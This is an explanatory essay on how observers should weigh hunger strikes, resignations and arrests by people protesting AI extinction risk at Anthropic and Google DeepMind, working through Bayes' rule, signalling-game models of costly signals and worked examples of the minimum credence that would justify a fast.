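# What observers should infer from costly protest about AI extinction risk

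## The protests, what they claim, and how evidence changes belief

Since September 2025, a few people have gone on hunger strike outside the offices of AI companies because they believe the companies are building systems that could kill everyone. Others with the same fear have resigned from research jobs at the companies, or have blockaded their offices and risked jail. These are costly protests, meaning public acts of dissent in which the protester bears a real loss, such as health, income, liberty or career.

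Most people who come across such a protest cannot judge the technical argument behind it. They see a person on a folding chair, a board showing the number of days since the last meal, and a claim that the work upstairs endangers every life on Earth. The fast is real and looks like evidence, so they have to decide which of their beliefs about AI it should change, and by how much.

### The hunger strikes

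On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, then 45, began a hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He took water, vitamins and electrolytes but no calories, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025) describes Reichstadter, who is not an AI researcher, as a former jewelry business owner from Florida who put a 20-year career on hold and moved to San Francisco in 2022 to warn people about advanced AI. In April 2022, he fasted for 14 days to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency.

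On the first day he left a letter with the lobby's security guard asking Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a meeting. He demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiation, and that Amodei explain what gives him the right to risk other people's lives. By the ninth day he was willing to accept less than all three. "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation," he says in Futurism's *Defiance AI-o*. About two weeks in, The San Francisco Standard reported that Anthropic had made no public response. The fast ended after 30 days, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026), and Anthropic went on developing its models.

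A few days after Reichstadter began, Denys Sheremet and Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, started a fast outside the London headquarters of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Trazzi's demand was narrower than Reichstadter's. He asked DeepMind to halt its development of frontier models (the most capable ones) if the other major companies also paused. He fainted during the fast and ended it on the advice of two doctors. Reports disagree on how long he lasted, but it was about six days by the dates in The San Francisco Standard, which has the two men starting together. Sheremet continued without him but also stopped before Reichstadter did.

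Trazzi later made a 22-minute documentary about the London strike. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, the forum post announcing it, he wrote that DeepMind employees had supported the protest internally. This is his own account, and support from employees is not a response from the company. He also became an organiser of the Stop the AI Race campaign. Futurism estimated that the campaign brought nearly 200 people to Anthropic's offices in 2026 to demand that Amodei publicly commit to a pause.

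Reichstadter belongs to Stop AI, an activist group whose members have blockaded AI offices since 2024. Police have arrested several of them, and one, Kaufmyn, was the first to stand trial in San Francisco. She says in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* that she and her co-organisers were already shifting their attention from company executives to the city's legislators.

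Elliot Callender, who is 22, began the most recent hunger strike on 23 November 2026 at Anthropic's headquarters. Four days earlier, on the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public, about 150 people had rallied outside the building, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had publicly resigned from the company in September. Callender mainly opposes recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are then even better at building AI systems.

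TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions that Callender published, and he said he would end his hunger strike if any one of them were met. Anthropic could meet one without closing down, by putting a warning on all its products headed "AI might kill everyone". It could meet another by halting all AI research and training and spending at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Two depend on governments, one requiring a ratified treaty that stops AI development and the other an executive order in California or Washington that halts RSI within the country. The other four don't involve persuading anyone. Callender would leave if his time seemed better spent elsewhere, if someone produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, or if his health fell below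 limits he had set in advance.

A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four days, and several others sat with him on Thanksgiving at a table laid with empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately reply when Davis asked for comment.

News reports give two day counts for this fast. On 27 November, TechSpot and Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, put Callender on his third day, while Davis put him on his fifth. The higher count is almost certainly right. It matches Callender's daily posts, which began on 23 November, and Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, reports that he was still fasting on 2 December, the tenth day by that count. The lower count probably comes from an update that was two days old when the articles appeared.

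### Five claims in one protest

A hunger strike has no fine print, and it is easy to hear it as a single statement that one either accepts or rejects. The strikers' letters and posts contain at least five:

1. AI could cause human extinction.
2. The probability of this is high enough to matter a great deal.
3. The danger is close.
4. The company in the building behind the protester is acting irresponsibly.
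5. Development should stop.

The strikers and their targets hardly disagree about the first of these. In his statement from London, Sheremet appealed to a public letter that calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI", which DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Amodei had both signed. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale devotes more than 90 pages to "catastrophic and existential risks", according to Gazetteer SF's *Faced with global extinction, anti-AI protestors ask Anthropic to ‘please stop’* (2026). The warning label that Callender wants would state more bluntly what the company has already told its investors. So an outsider who learns from a hunger strike that extinction is possible could have learned it from the company.

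The protests are vague about the probability of extinction. "AI might kill everyone" is true whether the chance is one in two or one in a thousand. Reichstadter and Sheremet both called the situation an emergency, but an emergency can be a small or a large chance of something terrible. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% could hold the same protest, with the same sign, as someone who thinks it is 60%.

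The word "emergency" also suggests a date without giving one. The companies have been more specific than the strikers about timing, at least for the step that worries Callender. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a chance of more than 60% that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. That forecast is about RSI, and it takes further argument to get from RSI to extinction, so someone could accept Clark's date and still think that the dangerous part is decades off or will never come.

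The fourth claim concerns conduct. Reichstadter wrote of Anthropic's "reckless actions". His complaint, which rests on the first claim, is that the company's own chief executive admits the danger and builds the technology anyway. Whether that is reckless depends on what would happen otherwise. A cautious company at the front of the field might lower the total risk if others would build the same systems with less care, or raise it if its presence speeds everyone up. A fast gives no evidence about which of these is right. The choice of building also doesn't show that the strikers think Anthropic is the worst offender. In a LessWrong discussion, *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, one supporter of the protest agreed that Anthropic was the more safety-conscious company and defended the location on tactical grounds. The supporter argued that Stop AI had already got into trouble for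 actions at OpenAI, where members had chained themselves up, and that a starving man at the entrance would cause more argument among employees who care about safety.

The strikers do not agree on what stopping means. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop. Trazzi wanted DeepMind to promise to stop if everybody else did. Callender would accept a treaty or a label. These differences matter because a company that makes a conditional promise loses little until its rivals agree, while halting alone might ruin it. The fifth claim also depends on how much risk is acceptable in exchange for what benefits, and on who gets to decide, which no evidence about AI can settle.

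People join these protests for other reasons too. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who sat with Reichstadter in 2025 and considered fasting herself, told The San Francisco Standard that AI was "a horrible threat" and cited lost jobs, data privacy and the environmental cost of data centres. She and Reichstadter also pointed to researchers who warn of extinction. If she had fasted, an observer would have had some trouble telling which belief the fast was evidence of.

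An observer can therefore change their mind about one claim but not the others. For example, they could reasonably come away from the Howard Street protest somewhat more worried about the probability of extinction, with no new opinion about Anthropic's conduct, and still against a unilateral halt.

### Credence and Bayes' rule

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy* described a hunger strike as an extreme, costly signal that can lead other people to update their beliefs. The commenter doubted that this one would reach anybody who was not already sympathetic, and wondered whether it was closer to self-harm than to protest. Updating a belief means changing how strongly one holds it because of new evidence, and there is an exact rule for doing so.

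A credence is a degree of belief, stated as a probability. Someone with a credence of 20% in rain today thinks rain is as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of five. A person's credence before seeing a piece of evidence is the prior, and their credence afterwards is the posterior. The rule for getting from the prior to the posterior is simplest with credences written as odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.

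Suppose a woman leaves for work with that prior of 20% for rain and sees her neighbour carrying an umbrella. She has learned over the years that he carries it on 60% of the days that turn out wet and 15% of the days that stay dry. He is therefore four times as likely to carry it if it is going to rain as if it is not. This number, 60% divided by 15%, is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her prior odds by this ratio. Her odds go from 1 to 4 to 4 to 4, so her credence in rain rises from 20% to 50%.

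In general, for a claim $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

where $P(H \mid E)$ means the probability of $H$ given that $E$ has happened. The left side is the posterior odds. On the right stand the prior odds and then the likelihood ratio.

People tend to overlook the denominator of that last fraction. If the neighbour carried his umbrella every day, the woman would learn nothing from seeing it, because he would be just as likely to carry it in sunshine as in rain. The likelihood ratio would be 1. A month without food fits very well with the claim that there is an emergency, but its strength as evidence also depends on how probable it is that this person would be fasting here if the danger from AI were small or remote. Reichstadter's earlier fast over the climate has some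 bearing on this. The climate is a serious cause and the fast is no mark against him, but it does show that he will go hungry for causes other than AI. That makes it easier to imagine him fasting outside Anthropic even if he is wrong about AI.

The rule also explains how two sensible people can give the same protest the same weight as evidence and still end up far apart. If the likelihood ratio is again 4, a figure used only for illustration, someone who starts with a credence of 50% moves to 80%. Someone who starts at 1% has prior odds of 1 to 99 and posterior odds of 4 to 99, which is a credence of a little under 4%.

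The likelihood ratio is specific to one piece of evidence and one claim, so a hunger strike has no single strength as evidence. The same fast may have a large ratio for one of the five claims, a ratio barely above 1 for another, and a huge one for a claim not on the list, namely that the person fasting is sincere.

### Sincerity and accuracy

Here, sincerity means that protesters believe what they say, and accuracy means that what they say is true. Sincerity is a fact about the protesters' minds, while accuracy is a fact about AI.

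Suppose the neighbour hates carrying his umbrella and takes it only when he really expects rain. When the woman sees him with it, she can be sure that he expects rain, but not that it will rain. He still expects rain on 15% of the days that stay dry, and her credence in rain still rises only to 50%. Now suppose that he forms his expectation each morning by tossing a coin, and believes the coin completely. He is as sincere as before, but he now expects rain on half of the wet days and half of the dry ones. The likelihood ratio for rain therefore drops to 1, and seeing the umbrella gives her evidence about what he believes but none about the weather.

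Treating a protest as evidence of extinction risk takes two inferences, one from the act to what the protester believes and another from that belief to the world. Either inference can be weak while the other is strong. Someone who is moved by Reichstadter's 30 days and concludes that extinction must be likely has checked that he is sincere but only assumed that he is right.

The opposite mistake, dismissing the risk because the protest is tactical, is at least as common. A fast is a tactic as well as a statement, and Callender has been open about this. Ferreira quotes him saying that it would be bad press for Anthropic if he had to go beyond 40 days. That doesn't show that the fast is a stunt, because people often apply pressure for things they believe in. Even if every hunger striker wanted only attention, the 90 pages in Anthropic's prospectus would be as well or as badly founded as before,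 so there could still be reason to worry.

Of the two questions, a fast looks more informative about sincerity, since few people would go a month without food for a belief they did not hold. But that depends on whether someone without the belief would gain enough from fasting to accept the hunger. Economists study this problem with models called signalling games.

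## How cost can make a message credible

A signalling game has a sender, who knows something, and a receiver, who wants to know it but sees only what the sender does. In a protest, the sender is the protester, who knows whether they believe that AI could kill everyone, and the receiver is anybody watching. In the simplest games of this kind, the sender only talks and faces no hunger, jail or lost pay.

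### When talking costs nothing

Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make, whether or not it is true or sincere. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* puts cheap talk at one end of a range and claims that listeners can verify at the other, where a speaker can stay silent but cannot lie. "I believe AI could kill us all" belongs at the cheap-talk end, because listeners can't verify that the speaker believes it.

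Cheap talk can still be informative. If two friends are trying to meet and one texts that she is at the north entrance, the other should believe her, since she gains nothing by misleading him. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extreme cases. When speaker and listener want the same thing, there is an equilibrium (a situation where neither can do better by changing only their own behaviour) in which the speaker reveals everything. When their interests are directly opposed, the listener does no better than by ignoring the speaker.

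The interests of protesters and their audiences usually align only in part. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a speaker in this position reports only a rough range in which the truth lies, and conveys more information when the two sides' interests are closer.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a researcher has a private estimate of the risk of extinction, and the public initially thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The public wants to respond in proportion to her estimate. She thinks people are complacent, so she wants them to respond as if her estimate were 10 points higher. She can't credibly give an exact figure, because if people took her at her word, she would say 40% whenever she thought 30%. But she can credibly say whether her estimate is "low" (below 30%) or "high" (above 30%). If she says "low", people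 respond as if her estimate were 15%, the middle of that range. If she says "high", they respond as if it were 65%. When her estimate is exactly 30%, she wants a response of 40%, which is 25 points from both, so she is indifferent between the two words. Below 30% she prefers the response to "low", and above 30% she prefers the response to "high", so she has no reason to lie.

If she wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, there would be no such line, and her words would carry no information. A protester who wants the public as alarmed as possible and a company that wants the public calm both have this problem.

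### Spence's job market

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how a cost can convey information that words alone cannot. An employer wants to know how productive job applicants are but cannot tell before hiring them. Suppose half of them are worth 1 to the employer and half are worth 2. Applicants can get education, which takes money, time and effort. It comes more easily to the more productive applicants, so an amount $y$ of education costs them only $y/2$, while it costs the less productive ones $y$. To isolate the signal, Spence assumed that education teaches nothing useful for the job.

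Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who studies ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would get without studying. A more productive applicant who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. So only the more productive applicants study, and the employer finds that the pay rule was right after seeing how the new workers turn out. The two types separate, meaning that they act differently and the employer can therefore tell them apart.

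Any threshold between 1 and 2 units would work. At 0.8 units the less productive applicants would study too, and at 2.5 nobody would.

Types pool when they act alike, and the employer then learns nothing from their actions. In one case, nobody studies. If the employer pays the average, 1.5, to people without education, a productive applicant has no reason to study and end up with 1.25. In another case, everybody studies. Suppose the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and only 1 to anyone with less. Studying then leaves the less productive with 1.1 and the more productive with 1.3, both better than 1. Every applicant bears a real cost, but the employer still can't tell who is more productive, so a costly act does not always work as a signal.

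Spence's main condition was that the signal must cost less for people who have the hidden quality. *Markets with Asymmetric Information*, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences published in 2001 when Spence shared the economics prize, stresses that the costs must differ by enough. The available signals also have to be the right size. Spence pointed out that if education came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would cost too little to deter less productive people, and three would cost too much for anyone.

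*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) gives the more general condition that the act must leave one type better off and the other worse off. This can happen because the types face different costs, as in Spence's example, or because they face the same cost but get different benefits. Biologists have their own version of the theory. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail is believable because a weak bird could not cope with the handicap, and Alan Grafen showed mathematically in 1990 that natural selection can keep such signals honest.

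### A protest as a signalling game

Hunger hurts insincere protesters as much as sincere ones, so a hunger strike's credibility depends mainly on a difference in benefits. Suppose every protester pays a cost $C$ and gains attention worth $W$. A sincere protester also gains $B$ from acting on conviction, perhaps self-respect or the hope of having helped prevent a catastrophe. Someone who doesn't protest gets 0.

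An insincere person who protests gets $W - C$ and a sincere one gets $W + B - C$. The types therefore separate when

$$W < C \le W + B$$

In words, the protest must cost more than the attention is worth, but no more than the attention and the conviction are worth together. The table shows the result for several costs and levels of attention, with $B$ fixed at 10.

| Cost $C$ | Attention $W$ | Insincere person gets | Sincere person gets | Who protests |
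|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | −4 | 6 | Only the sincere |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 11 | Both |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 11 | Both |
| 15 | 4 | −11 | −1 | Neither |

If protesting has a cost of 8 and brings attention worth 4, observers can be sure that a protester is sincere. If heavy publicity raises the value of the attention to 9, they can no longer be sure, even though the protesters are just as hungry as before. An observer who considers only the suffering would miss this change.

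The case with a cost of 3 could be an afternoon march, which many people would join for companionship even if they didn't believe in the danger. When the cost is 15, as it could be for a hunger strike, even people who sincerely believe in the danger stay at home. Observers therefore can't infer anything about AI researchers' beliefs from the fact that they aren't all on hunger strike.

In practice, insincere people would probably join gradually, because attention would shrink as observers grew suspicious. Suppose attention is worth 9 when everyone knows that all the protesters are sincere, and its value falls in proportion to the share who are. Insincere people will then join until attention is worth only 8 and faking breaks even, which happens when eight in nine protesters are sincere. If full attention were worth 16 instead, they would keep joining until they made up half the protest. Spence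 noted a similar limit for education, which may stop working as a signal if its rewards are so high relative to its cost that everyone gets it.

Real protests include more than the game's two types. Someone who fasted only because AI threatens jobs would also gain $B$ from acting on conviction. A fast can separate people with a conviction from people who want attention, but observers can learn what the conviction is only from what the protester says, which is cheap talk again.

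### Why the right and the wrong pool

Sincere protesters can be right or wrong about AI. Either way, they bear a cost of 8, gain 4 in attention and 10 from acting on conviction, and come out 6 ahead. If the cost rises to 15, both groups stay at home. No cost would lead one group to protest without the other, so they pool, and among sincere protesters, protesting gives no evidence about who is right.

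Spence anticipated this in a footnote, noting that a signal's cost can correlate with one ability but not another. An employer might learn from a degree that someone can work hard, but not whether they are kind.

Protest also differs from the job market in a more basic way. Spence's applicants know how productive they are, and the cost gets them to reveal it. Protesters know what they believe but not whether it is true, so a higher cost cannot get them to reveal whether it is true. A sixty-day hunger strike would be no better evidence of that than a thirty-day one. Even a bet, which pays out according to the truth, shows only how confident people are when they make it. Sincere believers might still be right more often than not, but that would depend on how they came to their belief.

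### Costs already paid and costs of backing down

In the protest game, people bear the whole cost at once. A hunger strike goes on for days or weeks, and part of its force comes from what the striker may do next. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) studies a similar problem, which is how a government can convince a rival that it will carry out a threat. The government can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens afterwards. This is convincing because a government that didn't care would not have accepted the expense. Or it can tie its hands, for example by making a public promise that would bring trouble at home if it backed down. A government that expected to give in would not have made such a promise, so the rival has reason to believe the threat.

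In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely. A hunger striker who vows to fast until the company gives in is in much the same position, because the vow increases both the pressure on the company and the risk of death.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two kinds of cost to Fearon's. Installment costs arise later, whether or not the sender follows through. The sender incurs reducible costs at the start and can recover them, at least partly, by following through. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters spends money now but will lose less if it goes to war. Quek stresses that most real signals mix several kinds of cost, and this is also true of protests.

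| Act | Already paid | Still to come, whatever the protester does | Due only on backing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended fast | Hunger so far | Any lasting damage to health | Embarrassment at stopping before the demands are met |
| Fixed-length fast | Hunger so far | Any lasting damage, probably smaller | Embarrassment at stopping before the announced day |
| Resignation | The job | Lower pay, if the next job pays less | Embarrassment at going back |
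| Arrest | Time in custody | Trial, possible sentence, criminal record | Little, unless the protester has vowed to return |

The hunger still ahead in an open-ended fast doesn't fit any of the columns. The striker can avoid it by stopping, and that relief is a reward for backing down, which is the opposite of tied hands. Each new day of fasting is fresh evidence of sincerity because the striker could have gone home and eaten instead.

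How far an open-ended fast commits a striker to continuing depends on what he or she has promised. Elliot Callender's published conditions let him leave if his time seemed better spent elsewhere, so he could stop at any point without breaking his word. His credibility therefore rests almost entirely on the days he has already fasted. Sky Parker, who joined him for a planned four days, told the company exactly how long it would have to wait. A known end date weakens a fast as pressure but not much as evidence of sincerity, since four days without food are equally unpleasant either way.

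Resigning mostly costs a person money and career prospects, and the amount varies greatly with the company shares they owned and where they go next. Protesters who risk arrest don't know the cost in advance. Someone who blocks a doorway may go home that evening or face a trial a year later. The signal is the cost they expected when they began the protest. A one-in-ten chance of a penalty worth 80 is an expected cost of 8, and receiving the penalty doesn't make one protester more sincere than the nine who avoid it.

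Quek also tested how people respond to the four kinds of cost. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over a disputed territory, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. The threat's cost was 0, 2 or 10 out of 10. When the cost was sunk, the average rating was 3.42 for no cost, 2.99 for a cost of 2 and 4.27 for a cost of 10. Tied-hands costs gave the same pattern, with only the large cost making the threat more convincing. A small installment cost was also no more convincing than none, and even a large one was not clearly more convincing. Reducible costs were the only kind for which the rating rose with each increase in cost, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

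These figures can't reliably rank the four kinds of cost. A threat that carries no cost should get the same rating whichever kind it lacks, but the ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so either the wording affected them or they were very noisy. Comparisons within each kind are safer, and they suggest that a token sacrifice may gain a protester nothing. However, they concern only whether a country will carry out its threat, which is closer to whether a striker will keep going than to whether the striker is right.

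### Costly signals in AI policy

Researchers brought these ideas into AI policy to study governments and companies, not protesters. The idea had received little attention in public debate about AI when Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Decoding Intentions* in 2023. The brief applied all four kinds of cost to AI. For example, a public commitment to test models ties a company's hands, while building test facilities sinks costs. Continuing to account for the chips in data centres is an installment cost, and investing in models whose workings people can interpret is a reducible cost. One of the brief's three case studies examined how companies signal through the way they release language models.

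CSET defined a costly signal as one for which the sender loses something by backing down or failing to keep a promise. Strictly, this definition covers only tied hands. It would exclude a completed 30-day fast, which is a clear case of a sunk cost.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, asked how AI developers could show that their work benefits society, and argued that stating their ethical commitments is not enough. A signal's credibility depends on how easily a company could send it without doing what it stands for, and on whether rewarding the signal gradually breaks its link to the company's conduct.

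In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) used the theory to ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. They found that sunk costs are badly suited to this. Both a peaceful and an aggressive America would want rivals to believe the assurance, so that they would not attack before the lead was secure. But the aggressive one would gain more from being believed, since it could then dominate everyone else.

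Suppose being believed is worth 14 to a peaceful state and 20 to an aggressive one. Both would send a signal that costs less than 14, and neither would send one that costs more than 20. If the cost is between 14 and 20, only the aggressive state would send it, so the signal would identify the wrong type. Something similar could happen with protests if a faker stood to gain more from publicity than a sincere protester gained from publicity and conviction together. That seems unlikely for a month-long hunger strike on water and vitamins, but less unlikely for a short protest in front of cameras by someone trying to build a following.

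Patell and Guest are somewhat more hopeful about reducible costs, such as assets held by a third party that the United States would get back only by keeping its word. They also warn that intentions can change after the signal. Beliefs can change too, so a resignation in September shows only what someone believed at the time.

### Net cost

A protest's credibility depends on its net cost to an insincere person, which is what they would give up by protesting minus what they would expect to gain. In the protest game this net cost is $C - W$, and the protest is a costly signal only if $C - W > 0$. Spence made the same allowance for education, counting benefits such as status as part of the return.

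Several small gains can together outweigh the cost of a protest. Suppose a protest has a cost of 8 and brings attention worth 4, status among fellow activists worth 2, donations worth 1 and a chance of a job with a campaign group worth 2. The total gain is 9, so an insincere person would come out ahead. The risk of losing status can also push people to take part. In a group that expects every member to risk arrest, someone who refuses may lose friends, so even members with doubts have a reason to go along. An arrest then shows little more than that the person belongs to the group, just as studying doesn't distinguish between workers in Spence's job market if everybody does it.

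Some rewards weaken the signal much less, because only a believer would want them. One example is Michaël Trazzi's role as an organiser of the Stop the AI Race campaign. Someone who thought the danger was imaginary would probably find it tedious to warn people about it, so most of the role's value belongs in $B$ and not in $W$. Money and fame, by contrast, are worth having whatever one believes about AI.

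Only gains that a protester could foresee affect how credible the protest is. An unknown person who fasts and unexpectedly becomes famous has sent as strong a signal as one who stays unknown, but the next person to fast knows that fame is possible. Guido Reichstadter had little reason to expect much press in 2025, but by the time Callender began, just after Anthropic's share sale, reporters were already paying attention to the company. Nothing suggests that Callender fasted for the publicity. Still, a day of fasting in 2026 was probably a slightly weaker signal than a day in 2025, because an insincere protester could have expected to gain more from it.

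The net cost of a protest also falls when the act takes less effort. A long, careful letter of protest used to show at least that the writer had spent time and thought on it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that AI systems weaken signals of this kind, because anyone can now produce such a letter with a short prompt. If AI made the letter equally easy for everyone, observers could no longer use it to distinguish people who care from people who don't. If AI only halved the effort for both groups, some of the difference between them would remain. AI hasn't made hunger strikes easier, because protesters still have to go without food themselves.

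## What a costly act shows about the protester's beliefs

Going a month without food is good evidence that a person believes in some danger, but not good evidence of how strongly they believe in it. Someone might fast because they are almost sure that AI will kill everyone, or because they think there is a small chance of it and can't bear to do nothing. To see how much confidence the act requires, it helps to start with a protester who simply weighs the harm of fasting against the good it might do.

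### The lowest credence that would justify a fast

Suppose the protester is a perfect altruist, who values a year of a stranger's life as much as a year of their own. Let $p$ be their credence that AI will cause a catastrophe if nothing stops it, $q$ the chance that their protest would avert it, $V$ what would be saved and $C$ what the protest costs them. The protest is worthwhile if its expected benefit is at least as large as its cost:

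$$p \times q \times V \ge C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p \ge \frac{C}{q \times V}$$

Suppose a fast has a 1-in-40 chance of killing a protester who would otherwise live another 40 years. The average cost is then one year of life. If eight billion people have 40 years left each, $V$ is $3.2 \times 10^{11}$ life-years. If the protester gives the fast a one-in-a-billion chance of success, $q$ is $10^{-9}$. Then $q \times V$ is 320 life-years, and the lowest credence that would justify the fast is 1/320, or about 0.3%.

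So an altruist who thinks the chance of catastrophe is only 0.3% could still have good reason to go on hunger strike. Even to fast to the death, giving up all 40 years, the altruist would need a credence of only 12.5%. Counting future generations would raise $V$ and lower both figures.

The size of a sacrifice is a better measure of the protester's confidence when the cause is smaller. Suppose the same altruist fasts because a dam might burst above a village of 500 people, and the fast has a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting the dam repaired. The villagers stand to lose 20,000 life-years, so $q \times V$ is 2, and the altruist must think the dam is at least 50% likely to burst. An identical fast over AI could come from someone with less than a hundredth of that confidence.

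These figures are minimums, and a protester's actual credence may be far higher. They also depend heavily on $q$. Nobody knows its true value, but the calculation uses the protester's own guess, however wrong it may be. If a protester puts their chance of success at one in a hundred billion, the minimum credence rises to 31%. At one in a trillion, the formula gives more than 100%, so no credence is high enough.

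People who act may therefore be less afraid than people who don't, so an observer who judges fear by sacrifice can rank them in the wrong order. An altruist who thinks catastrophe is 50% likely, but that a fast has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing it, would expect fasting to save 0.16 life-years and would stay at home. Another who thinks catastrophe is only 1% likely, but that a fast has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it, would expect to save 3.2 life-years and would fast.

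### Protesters who mainly value their own lives

Few people are perfect altruists. Someone who cares only about their own remaining 40 years has a $V$ of 40, so a one-in-a-billion chance of saving those years is worth a little over one second of life to them. Even if they were certain of doom, they would give up a year of life by fasting only if they thought the fast had at least a 1-in-40 chance of working.

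Most people are somewhere in between. The table uses the same cost and chance of success as the first example and varies only how much the protester cares about strangers.

| Value of a stranger's year, compared with one's own | Lowest credence that justifies the fast |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.3% |
| One tenth | 3% |
| One hundredth | 31% |
| One thousandth | No credence is enough |

If an ordinary, fairly selfish person went on hunger strike over AI, it would suggest that they were very confident in the danger or thought one fast could achieve a great deal. But hunger strikers are probably less selfish than most people, because those who care most about strangers are the most likely to fast. They need less confidence in the danger, or in what a fast can achieve, to decide to go on one.

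Guido Reichstadter, who fasted outside Anthropic for 30 days in 2025, often mentions his family. According to Fox 5 DC's *Protester comes down from Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge after nearly a week*, he protests out of concern for his two children and for humanity. If he counted only his own remaining 40 years and, say, 70 for each child, $V$ would be 180 life-years. He would then have to believe his fast had at least a 0.6% chance of averting the catastrophe, which is very optimistic for one person's protest. His concern for humanity, or some motive that the formula leaves out, must therefore explain much of his decision to fast.

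### Duty, belonging and distress

Some protesters don't weigh costs and benefits. In the interview *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, Reichstadter said, "I can't live with myself if I let the society sleepwalk into disaster." He was describing a duty, and people can feel bound by a duty whatever their chances of success.

Philosophers disagree about whether there can be a duty to protest without hope of success. The Blog of the APA's *Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (2025) defends such a duty with the example of Jewish ghetto residents who fought the Nazis knowing they could not win. It holds that the wrong was grave enough to warrant a response even though they could not avert it. LSE's *What's the point of protest?* (2023) argues against such a duty, using the campaign to boycott and divest from apartheid South Africa. People had good reason to join because such campaigns can work. If they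 had known that the campaign would make no difference, joining might still have felt good, but it would not have seemed morally valuable.

An observer needs to know which view the protester holds more than which view is right. If protesters act from duty alone, their decision doesn't depend on $q$, and the bound no longer applies. They must still believe that someone is doing something gravely wrong, but they may believe this without much confidence that extinction will happen. Reichstadter complained to The San Francisco Standard that Anthropic was putting his children's lives at risk. A parent can reasonably object to that even if the risk is 2%, just as a parent can object to a stranger playing Russian roulette with their children, however many empty chambers the gun has.

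Belonging is another motive. In *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues (2021) compared three possible sources of willingness to fight and die for a cause: sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other benefits; moral conviction; and identity fusion, in which a cause becomes part of how people define themselves. The researchers measured fusion by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as "I am one with my position on gun control".

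Six studies, three on gun rights and three on abortion, compared fusion, sacred values and moral conviction as predictors of willingness to sacrifice oneself. Five had American participants and one had Spanish participants. Fusion was consistently the strongest predictor when all three were considered together. In the first study, with 291 participants, each extra point on the seven-point fusion scale went with 0.18 points more willingness to sacrifice oneself, compared with 0.08 for sacred values. Moral conviction added nothing detectable once the other two were in the model. All three together explained only about a fifth of the variation, and saying on a survey that one would die for gun rights is very different from doing it. Still, the pattern was the same for supporters and opponents of each cause. Since the two sides hold opposite views, willingness to make sacrifices can't be a good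 guide to which of them is right.

In 1964, the Freedom Summer project recruited volunteers to go to Mississippi, where they faced arrest and violence for helping Black residents register to vote. McAdam (1986), in *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism*, compared the applications of 720 people who went with those of 241 who applied but didn't go. Those who went had more ties to other participants, belonged to more organisations and had done more civil rights work before. All 961 had cared enough to apply, so whether they went depended a good deal on whom they knew. By the same reasoning, a person who risks arrest with Stop AI, the group Reichstadter belongs to, may be no more worried about AI than someone who stays at home and has no activist friends.

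Distress can also push people to act. In June 2022, Reichstadter climbed the Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge in Washington after the Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion. He told Dawson, in *Father atop a DC bridge to protest Supreme Court*, that he had a very strong emotional reaction to the ruling, and that after a draft leaked he would wake up "gasping for air". He climbed the bridge again in May 2026, and Washingtonian's *DC's "Bridge Guy" Speaks!* (2026) describes this climb as an unplanned emotional reaction to an event where Senator Bernie Sanders had spoken about the existential threat from AI.

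None of this makes the protester insincere. People who are afraid usually believe there is something to be afraid of, but fear isn't proportional to probability. A parent can be frantic about a 1% risk to a child and calm about a 30% risk to a pension. The strength of the emotion behind a protest is therefore better evidence of how much is at stake for the protester than of how likely they think the harm is.

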